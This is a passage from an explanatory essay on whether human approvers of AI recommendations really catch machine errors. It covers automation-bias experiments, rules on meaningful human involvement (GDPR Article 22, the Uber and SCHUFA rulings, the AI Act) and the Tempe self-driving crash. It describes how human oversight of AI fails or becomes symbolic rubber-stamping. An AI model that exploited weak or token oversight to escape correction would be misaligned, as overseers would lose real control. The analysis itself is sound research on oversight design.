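One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last block they scored 52%, while physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Neither group was simply copying, because anyone who copied an AI that was always wrong would have scored zero.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Forming an opinion first protects someone from a wrong AI answer only if that opinion is good. Buçinca's participants could identify the ingredient about half the time without help, and the pictures were straightforward. In the heart-sound trial, the mismatched cues may have left physicians with a poor first opinion, or with so little confidence in it that they gave it up when the AI disagreed.

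The AIs also failed in different ways. The AI in the food experiment made mistakes throughout, while the physicians began with a system that was right nine times out of ten and may have kept trusting it after it deteriorated. The studies' comparisons differed too. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three forcing designs, so their result is stronger evidence for forcing in general than for having people answer first.

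Chance may also have contributed. With 48 physicians divided between groups, a 13-point gap in one block is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but better evidence that it does little good when a system fails badly and the approver finds the task hard. The dermatology experiment fits this reading. All of its physicians answered before seeing CORA's advice, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the advice contradicted.

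### What years of approving do to skill

A first opinion is useful only while the approver can still form a good one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that oversight itself weakens this ability, because people who approve a machine's work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and reach conclusions themselves. As they get out of practice, they fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an AI agent will do what its plan describes or that a program is correct because it passes its tests. The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work.

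Newcomers may be worse off than veterans. A caseworker who spent ten years calculating incomes by hand may lose that skill, but one who joined after the AI system may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself, because developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired or unskilled people approve bad actions, a later version may learn that those actions were acceptable.

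This argument relies on other people's research, some of which measures something else. One study it cites found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that finding is about brain activity during the task, not a lasting loss of ability. Programmers may also take shortcuts because they are short of time.

An analysis of 43 clinical trials, cited by Knowable Magazine, concluded that doctors find more polyps, or growths in the bowel, during colonoscopies when they use AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of examinations done without it afterwards.

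The Polish study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which is different from noticing an AI's mistakes. But the two abilities probably overlap, so a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's errors cannot safely assume that their skills will stay the same after they start using it.

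### When overriding makes things worse

An approver who resists the machine more often isn't necessarily a better safeguard. If her decision is final, she makes the results more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces:

p × h > (1 − p) × f

As before, p is the error rate and h is her catch rate; f is the share of right recommendations that she changes to wrong ones. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and she corrects 60% of those but changes 4% of the right ones to wrong. Over 1,000 claims she corrects 30 errors and adds 38, so the agency would have made fewer mistakes without her. It might still want her to review claims if wrongly evicting someone is far worse than wrongly paying them.

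Physicians frequently dismiss a model's correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions, which makes them less accurate than they could be. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of this gap may reflect how physicians questioned the model rather than a refusal to believe it.

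The dermatology experiment has the same pattern. The published figures imply that CORA was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, while physicians with its help were right in 82.6% of all their decisions. They rejected its correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong themselves. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals overrode the fair model partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred.

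Human reviewers still catch some machine errors. When Chanda's physicians disagreed with a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time. The child-welfare staff in Green's survey who overrode many of their tool's errors had information about families that the tool lacked. People are most likely to improve on a machine's answer when they have information or knowledge that it lacks, and least likely when they are working from the same data.

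### From the laboratory to the office

These experiments can show that an answer on a screen changes people's decisions, because researchers assign the answers and usually know which ones are wrong. An agency seldom knows which answers are wrong in its own cases. Often, a study is also possible only in a laboratory. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the American hiring experiment, told HCAMag that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

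The percentages do not transfer directly to a workplace. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the later mammograms and a quarter of the food questions, far more than most organisations would tolerate. Participants had only a short time to get to know a system that staff might use for years. Some tasks also left out much of the job. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging experiment, gave trainee doctors written descriptions of scans instead of the scans, and notes that its small sample may limit how widely the findings apply.

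It is hard to tell whether real approvers would do better or worse. A caseworker who has seen the system mishandle four-weekly pay before will look for that error again, and she may care more about a claimant's home than a volunteer cares about a carbohydrate question. But she also has a queue to clear, a manager to answer to and very few errors to find. Neely would not expect a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day to outperform physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That is a reasonable guess, but the heart-sound trial is limited evidence for it, because the trial involved one diagnostic skill and a sudden, extreme failure, and 38% of the physicians were still in training.

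In some workplaces, people also disagree about the right answer. A claimant's income has a correct value, but two honest recruiters may disagree about who deserved a job or what would have been fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that such disagreement makes it much harder to show whether a machine unduly influenced someone, and that expert testimony appears to be the only viable proof for now.

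## The record an approval leaves and how courts judge it

When the evicted claimant's lawyer asks how the housing agency reached its decision, the agency can produce one line from a log, with a staff number, two timestamps, the decision and the version of the AI system. That line proves that somebody with the caseworker's login clicked a button, but it doesn't show whether she decided anything, which a court may need to know.

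### What the log leaves out

To judge the approval, an investigator needs to see the screen as it was at the time. If the agency corrects the claimant's income during the appeal, anyone who opens the case afterwards will see 1,246 euros a month, well under the limit, and wonder how the caseworker missed it. A saved copy of the screen would show that she saw 2,300 euros and no payslips.

The version number lets the agency rerun the claim only if it has kept that version of the system, along with the settings, rules and documents the system used that day. Even then, some systems, including many language models, can give different answers to the same input. It is safer to save the recommendation itself, with the reason and confidence score the caseworker saw.

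The log records the forty seconds between opening and approval, but not what she did in that time. A list of the documents she opened would be more informative. It would also need to include the documents she could have opened, because ignoring a payslip on the same screen is different from not logging in to a separate archive while hundreds of claims were waiting.

The reasons she records are also useful, if they are her own. "Income above limit" only repeats the recommendation. "Two May payslips, total 2,300 euros" would show that she had checked the evidence and made the same mistake as the system. Without a reason like this, nobody can tell her mistake from inattention. The agency could address the mistake by teaching staff about four-weekly pay.

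An investigator also has to know what else the caseworker could have done. The log records that she chose Approve over Return, but not that Return would have sent the claim back to the same software, or whether she was allowed to hold the case and telephone the claimant. The agency also can't tell from one approval whether she ever refused. It needs her refusals over several months, the outcome of each, and her colleagues' figures for similar claims. If nobody in the office has returned a claim since January, the cause is probably not specific to her.

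*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI, recommends that logs also record how uncertain the model was, whether the software prompted the person to look more closely, and whether and why the person agreed. In the housing case, such a log would record that the system showed 96% confidence in a wrong answer.

### The Uber drivers

In Europe, disputes over whether a person really made a decision often arise under Article 22 of the GDPR, sometimes called the Kafka provision. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), its main rule covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated data processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions unless an exception applies, such as consent. Even then, they can usually contest the result and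 ask for a human to intervene.

An organisation can therefore escape the rule by showing that a person took a real part in the decision. Uber tried this after deactivating four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Each driver received a message saying the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, three of the messages gave no specific details of what the driver had done. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them.

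Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that employees on its risk team then investigated. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond those the software supplied. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber also said that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. As described, this approval step was much stronger than the housing agency's.

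The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's. The court therefore never had to examine what the risk team had done.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did examine it, and on 4 April 2023 ruled for three of the four drivers. It found Uber had not shown the human involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The risk team worked in Kraków and had given these drivers no chance to respond. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case, quotes the court's complaint that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge.

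Uber's process could begin with a warning and a temporary block. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had then spoken to other drivers and used those conversations to decide whether to make the block permanent.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. BDK Advokati reports that the court considered this enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

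Uber's defence failed because it gave the court a description of its procedure but too little evidence of what anyone had done in the three cases. The court did not establish that the employees in Kraków had done nothing, and they may have spent an hour on each driver. In a statement quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Uber maintained that its decisions were based on meaningful human review and said the ruling concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

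Better records might have changed the result. Uber could have produced dated notes by both employees, listing the trips they examined and what they found beyond the software's signal. It could also have used training records to show that the employees were competent to do the review. If, for example, the team had cleared 150 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged and recorded why, Uber could have shown that its employees sometimes changed the outcome.

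The fourth driver's case suggests that the court might have accepted less than this. An interview shows that a person was involved, but an employee can hold one after making up their mind. The court was deciding whether a human had meaningfully intervened, which is easier to show than that the human would have noticed a false accusation.

### What Uber had to explain

Because the court treated the three decisions as solely automated, Uber had to give those drivers meaningful information about the logic behind the decisions, including the factors involved and their relative weight at an aggregate level. Uber objected that the information was a trade secret and could help people evade its fraud checks, but the court found that this did not justify withholding all of it.

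In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from the EU agency Eurofound, gives the penalty as 584,000 euros, plus 4,000 euros for each further day. Uber had sufficiently explained its decision about a third driver, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the company had supplied more information only about the human review and had again argued that the decisions were not automated. By then it was too late for Uber to prove that, and the drivers still did not know how the software had assessed them.

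The Court of Appeal also limited this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so a company that proves its approvers did real work owes no explanation under the same provision. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) argues that people also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision but an algorithm played a crucial part. Austria's data protection authority had taken this broader view in 2020. The AI Act later added a separate right to an explanation for many decisions based on high-risk systems, which partly fills the gap.

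In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, 824.99 million euros, over other deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated in the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. These included temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings.

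Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021 (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The regulator says Uber has already appealed (Engadget, *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*). This dispute is about whether a person was involved at all, whereas the 2023 court case was about whether the involvement Uber described was real.

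### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Article 22 may apply to an earlier step even if a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

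In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A German court had told the judges that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection that would exist if only the lender's decision counted. SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would not have to explain it, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

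Gellert and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Article 22 arguably did not apply if a bank employee refused a loan on an AI system's recommendation. After SCHUFA, a bank can't safely assume this. But in that case, one organisation produced the score and another acted on it. When a housing agency runs its own AI system, it has access to both the recommendation and the final decision, so the gap created by that split does not arise. The judgment leaves open how far its reasoning applies to an approval step inside one organisation.

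The "draws strongly" test is also a poor way to tell whether an approver is paying attention, for the same reason that a high approval rate is. It measures how much the machine determines the result, which matters to a claimant who wants an explanation. An investigator needs different evidence to establish whether the caseworker could have caught an error.

### What regulators count as meaningful

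European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, agreed in 2018, try to define human involvement more directly. As Metikoš summarises the standard, the intervention must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines add that this person should consider all the relevant data. They treat a decision as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it.

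Britain has put a similar idea into statute. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than the older rules did, but gives people safeguards such as the right to contest them. *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that an organisation could avoid the safeguards with human involvement that is meaningful only in form. For example, it could send a person the cases where the model's output is uncertain, and let a person rubber-stamp the rest.

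The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives more practical detail in its AI guidance. Reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Uber had much the same problem in its Amsterdam case. The ICO wrote this guidance under the earlier law and set out to revise it for the 2025 Act.

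In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. The draft covers the people who intervene, the design of the technology, the working process and the organisation's governance. It goes beyond an employee's qualifications because someone with the right training and formal authority may still have too little time, or work from a screen that presents the algorithm's answer as settled.

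### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, comes up when someone challenges a decision.

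Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...", which it calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the provision appears to be the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The European Parliament had earlier cited experiments when it warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final Act contains little about that research.

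The paper's main criticism is that this duty falls on the provider, while the bias occurs in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Workload, motivation and management can contribute to the bias, and a provider has little control over them. The deployer has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

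Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one, despite a warning. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* proposes that the technical standards that will fill in the Act's details should refer to current research on automation bias, so that compliance requires more than a warning in a manual.

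The Act also requires little record of what approvers do. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must record when the system was used, the database it searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, but need not record what those people looked at or why they agreed. A housing agency that kept its logs for only six months might have none left by the time a claimant's case reached court.

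Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, no organisation has to comply with Article 14 in December 2026, and courts have not yet decided what "effectively" requires.

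### Doctors who must review a refusal

Some American states have written more specific rules for health insurers. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually before an insurer refuses a claim or advance approval for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

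California's law specifies more of the evidence. It requires a clinician competent in the medical issues to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Texas, by contrast, has since September 2025 prohibited insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part, though they may use one for administrative support or to detect fraud.

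Arizona's rule would clearly prohibit the practice former Cigna doctors described, in which they signed refusals in batches without opening any files. It would be much harder to enforce against a director who opens each file for a minute and agrees with the software every time. The law sets no minimum time, and a regulator can't observe independent judgement directly. The regulator would have to rely on evidence such as which parts of the file the director opened, what reasons they gave, and whether they ever disagreed. State insurance laws like Arizona's generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the nH Predict litigation.

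The tests ask for different things:

| Test | Presence | Competence | Authority | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the European guidelines | More than a token gesture | Required | Power to change the decision | Not measured |
| SCHUFA ruling | May not be enough | Not addressed | Not addressed | How strongly the decision depends on the score |
| UK Act of 2025 and ICO guidance | "Meaningful" involvement | Expected by the ICO | Expected by the ICO | Influence on the decision |
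| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required for high-risk systems | Required | Required | Oversight must aim to reduce risk |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Individual review of each refusal | Must be a medical director | Implied | Independent judgement, not measured |

"Effect" could mean that the person influences decisions or that the person prevents harm. SCHUFA and the British rules are about influence. The AI Act comes closest to requiring that the person prevent harm, but it doesn't require an organisation to measure how many errors its approvers catch. A well-trained caseworker who has the power to refuse, reads every payslip and returns some claims each week could satisfy most of these tests and still approve every error involving four-weekly pay.

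### Defensive paperwork and surveillance

A legal duty to prove human involvement gives organisations a reason to demand more documentation, which could make approvers' decisions worse. If the caseworker has 500 claims to review in an eight-hour day and spends 20 seconds writing a reason for each, she has about 38 seconds to examine each claim instead of 58.

She will also learn which sentences keep her out of trouble. Within a month, many of her reasons may be stock phrases, or she may ask a language model to write them. Such reasons could mislead a court more than an empty field would, because a fluent paragraph about the claimant's circumstances looks like evidence that somebody considered them.

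The agency can avoid much of this burden by having the software save data it already has, such as the screen, the recommendation, the documents available and the documents opened. This takes none of the caseworker's time. The software could then prompt her for a written reason in a random 1 in 25 cases, immediately after she decides and whichever button she clicked. At two minutes each, 20 reasons would take 40 minutes a day. Asking only about refusals would take even less time, but it would give her another motive to approve.

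Under sampling, a case that ends up in court will probably have no written reason. The agency may decide this is unacceptable when someone could lose their home. It could then require caseworkers to write a reason for every refusal of housing benefit, even when they agree with the system, but it would have to assign each of them far fewer claims.

Surveillance is a harder problem, because a detailed record of a decision also shows how the employee works. A manager who can see that one caseworker takes 70 seconds per claim while her colleagues take 50 may use this in her appraisal. The caseworker might then hurry, or leave files open to look thorough. Data protection law covers her as well as the claimant, so the agency must justify what it collects and limit how long it keeps it. Recording her keystrokes or her face would be hard to justify if a list of the documents she opened would serve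 the same purpose.

An employer can limit misuse by keeping individual records from line managers and opening them only after a complaint or an incident. Aviation has comparable limits on cockpit voice recordings. In the United States, the NTSB may not release them to the public, although it can publish relevant parts of a transcript. An employer can't promise complete confidentiality, because a court may order it to hand over its records.

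The agency may prefer a short log because a saved image of the screen with no payslips on it would be evidence that the agency had designed the approval step badly. That image may be the caseworker's best protection, because without it the surviving evidence is mainly her staff number and the time she clicked.

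## How incident reviews arrive at the approver

An investigator starts with the eviction and works backwards. The claimant lost the flat because payments to the landlord stopped, and they stopped because the agency refused the claim after a caseworker clicked Approve on the refusal. Each of these steps has a date and a document. Earlier decisions are much harder to trace, because the engineer who wrote the income rule may have left, and nobody kept minutes of the meeting where people decided to leave the payslips off the screen.

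The caseworker is therefore the first person the investigator finds and the one with the clearest record. She was also the last person who could have stopped the refusal, and it is easy to imagine her doing so because she only had to press the other button. A better screen or a smaller queue is harder to imagine because several people would have had to decide differently. Psychologists have also found that people more readily see something as a cause if it breaks a norm, as Awad, Levine and colleagues note in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). Approving a wrong refusal breaks the norm that an approver should check, while a screen that has looked the same for three years seems normal.

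### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division was testing the car with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the car, which acted without her approval unless she intervened. But investigators still had to judge the last human in an automated system, as they would with an approver, and they had unusually good evidence. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

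The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore failed to predict that she would keep walking into the car's path.

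| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
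| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber had chosen the one-second delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within set limits. Otherwise, it would slow down gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

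The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

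With both kinds of braking unavailable, preventing the crash depended on Vasquez. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where the NTSB said she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers disputed that she was watching the show and said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

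Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, it removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to do both jobs and sometimes look away from the road to use the tablet. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom watched the footage. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the others.

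### One crash, several verdicts

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

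The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. The official finding still named the last link as the probable cause, although the board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations.

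The NTSB does not assign blame, but its ranking affected how people understood the crash. The news report that LAist carried on Vasquez's sentencing changed "probable cause" to "the main cause".

The criminal cases also ended differently for the company and the operator. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

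### Negligence, or a job designed to fail

At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The evidence for negligence is substantial. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including on pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and had banned phone use. Investigators found no sign that she was tired or intoxicated. They calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

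Vasquez's lawyer argued that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The NTSB's analysis gives this some support, citing consistent research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially rare ones. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the events predictable "except for the exact time and place".

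These readings are compatible. Suppose a conscientious operator, working alone, looks away 5% of the time. If dangerous moments occur at random, Vasquez, who looked down 34% of the time, was about seven times as likely to miss one, and she was responsible for that added risk. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. With enough trips, a dangerous moment will come while a conscientious operator is glancing at the tablet, and the car would have had no better protection then than it had with Vasquez.

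*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes criteria that help separate the two parts of the job. A responsibility should be clear, suit its context, be practically achievable, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A ban on watching television meets all four criteria, but a duty to watch the road without a single lapse while also recording events on a tablet is unachievable and combines conflicting tasks.

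### How the outcome changes the judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about a third. Those told that the British had won put it at more than half, even though Fischhoff had asked them to answer as if they did not know the result.

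A police visibility test in Tempe shows how this can affect an investigation. An officer driving the Volvo could see a colleague with a bicycle 637 feet ahead, but the officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew that somebody would be there. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds is more convincing because the agency reconstructed the operator's view from recorded positions and assumed that even an attentive driver might not look beyond her own lane until the road straightened.

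Suppose the housing caseworker can see the payslips, and 20 of her 500 claims that day show two paydays in one month. The recommendation is wrong in two of those 20, so a claim with two paydays has a 10% chance of an error. An investigator who opens one of the two wrong claims after an eviction will see the same paydays as an obvious warning. If a proper check takes five minutes, the caseworker would have needed 100 minutes to check all 20 claims and find both errors. That might be well worth it to save two people's homes, but the agency would have had to give her the time.

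Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how things turned out. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in cases where a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. The anaesthetists were experienced professionals, and their task was much like an investigator's.

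A bad outcome can be useful evidence when nobody knows what the person did, because careless decisions cause more harm on average. But the anaesthetists already had a description of the care, so knowing how long the injury lasted gave them no further evidence of the care's quality. Similarly, two caseworkers might each approve the same kind of wrong refusal after an equally brief look. If one claimant borrows the rent from a sister and the other loses the flat, probably only the second caseworker will face an investigation.

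### Where the questions stop

An investigator can trace an accident back through several causes. The Tempe car hit Herzberg because its operator was looking down. The operator's attention mattered so much because Uber had limited the car's braking and removed the second operator. Uber could make those choices without an independent risk assessment because it had no safety division and Arizona did not require developers to submit a safety plan. The engineer Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix. A distracted operator is a familiar explanation, and an employer can retrain or dismiss her within a week.

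The investigator's method also affects which causes a review finds. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals to see what each assumed about how accidents happen. All eight described accidents as causes combining along a path towards the harm, and they mostly directed investigators to human, technical, organisational and informational factors. The researchers called the consequence "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". If an agency's incident form has a box for the approver's name but none for what was on her screen, its files will name many approvers but seldom record what they saw.

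Lundberg and colleagues studied manuals rather than investigators at work, so they did not measure how often a method leads to a wrong conclusion. Their principle also applies to investigators who prefer organisational explanations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends generally assuming that a system's operators acted in good faith and made the best judgements they could with the information they had. This is a useful corrective to blaming the nearest person, but almost every organisation has tight budgets and imperfect supervision. An investigator who looks only for these problems will find them, and in Tempe might never have asked for the phone records.

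### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it, whether or not anybody intended this.

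One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Much of the blame fell on the control-room operators, who had wrongly believed a valve was closed. But the indicator light they relied on showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over immediately. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar idea under the name "liability sink".

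Elish interpreted a handful of famous accidents, which shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The Tempe crash fits only partly. Only the operator was convicted of a crime, and the company faced no charges, but she could have braked, so she had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" implies.

Awad and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide the blame. In one online study, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In the scenario most like an approval step, the main driver headed towards a pedestrian, the second driver did nothing, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. The table shows the average of these two ratings for each driver.

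| Main driver and monitor | Rating for main driver | Rating for monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |

When a machine drove and a human monitored, the human's blame rating was 16 points higher than the machine's. But human monitors received almost the same rating when the main driver was another human. The gap arose because participants blamed the machine less when a human had also failed. Blame did not shift from the machine to the human, although the image of a crumple zone might suggest that it would.

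In a second study, a fully autonomous car that made the same mistake, or its manufacturer, received a blame rating of 76. The rating fell to just under 60 when the car had a human monitor who also failed to act. A company could therefore face less public blame after adding a monitor, even if the monitor didn't make anyone safer.

Having the last chance to act did not in itself increase a driver's rating. Participants also judged humans and machines about equally when only one driver made a mistake. The gap between them disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between killing one person and killing five. All the participants read short stories that left out details such as workload and screen design, which investigators may spend months examining. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the public or a jury might react to the first news reports than of what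 a careful incident review would conclude.

### What a thousand errors leave behind

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors, and every error that the approver misses leads to an incident. There will be 50 incidents if she catches 95% of the errors and 1,000 if she catches none. In both cases, every incident file will contain her approval of the error, because the errors she stopped never became incidents.

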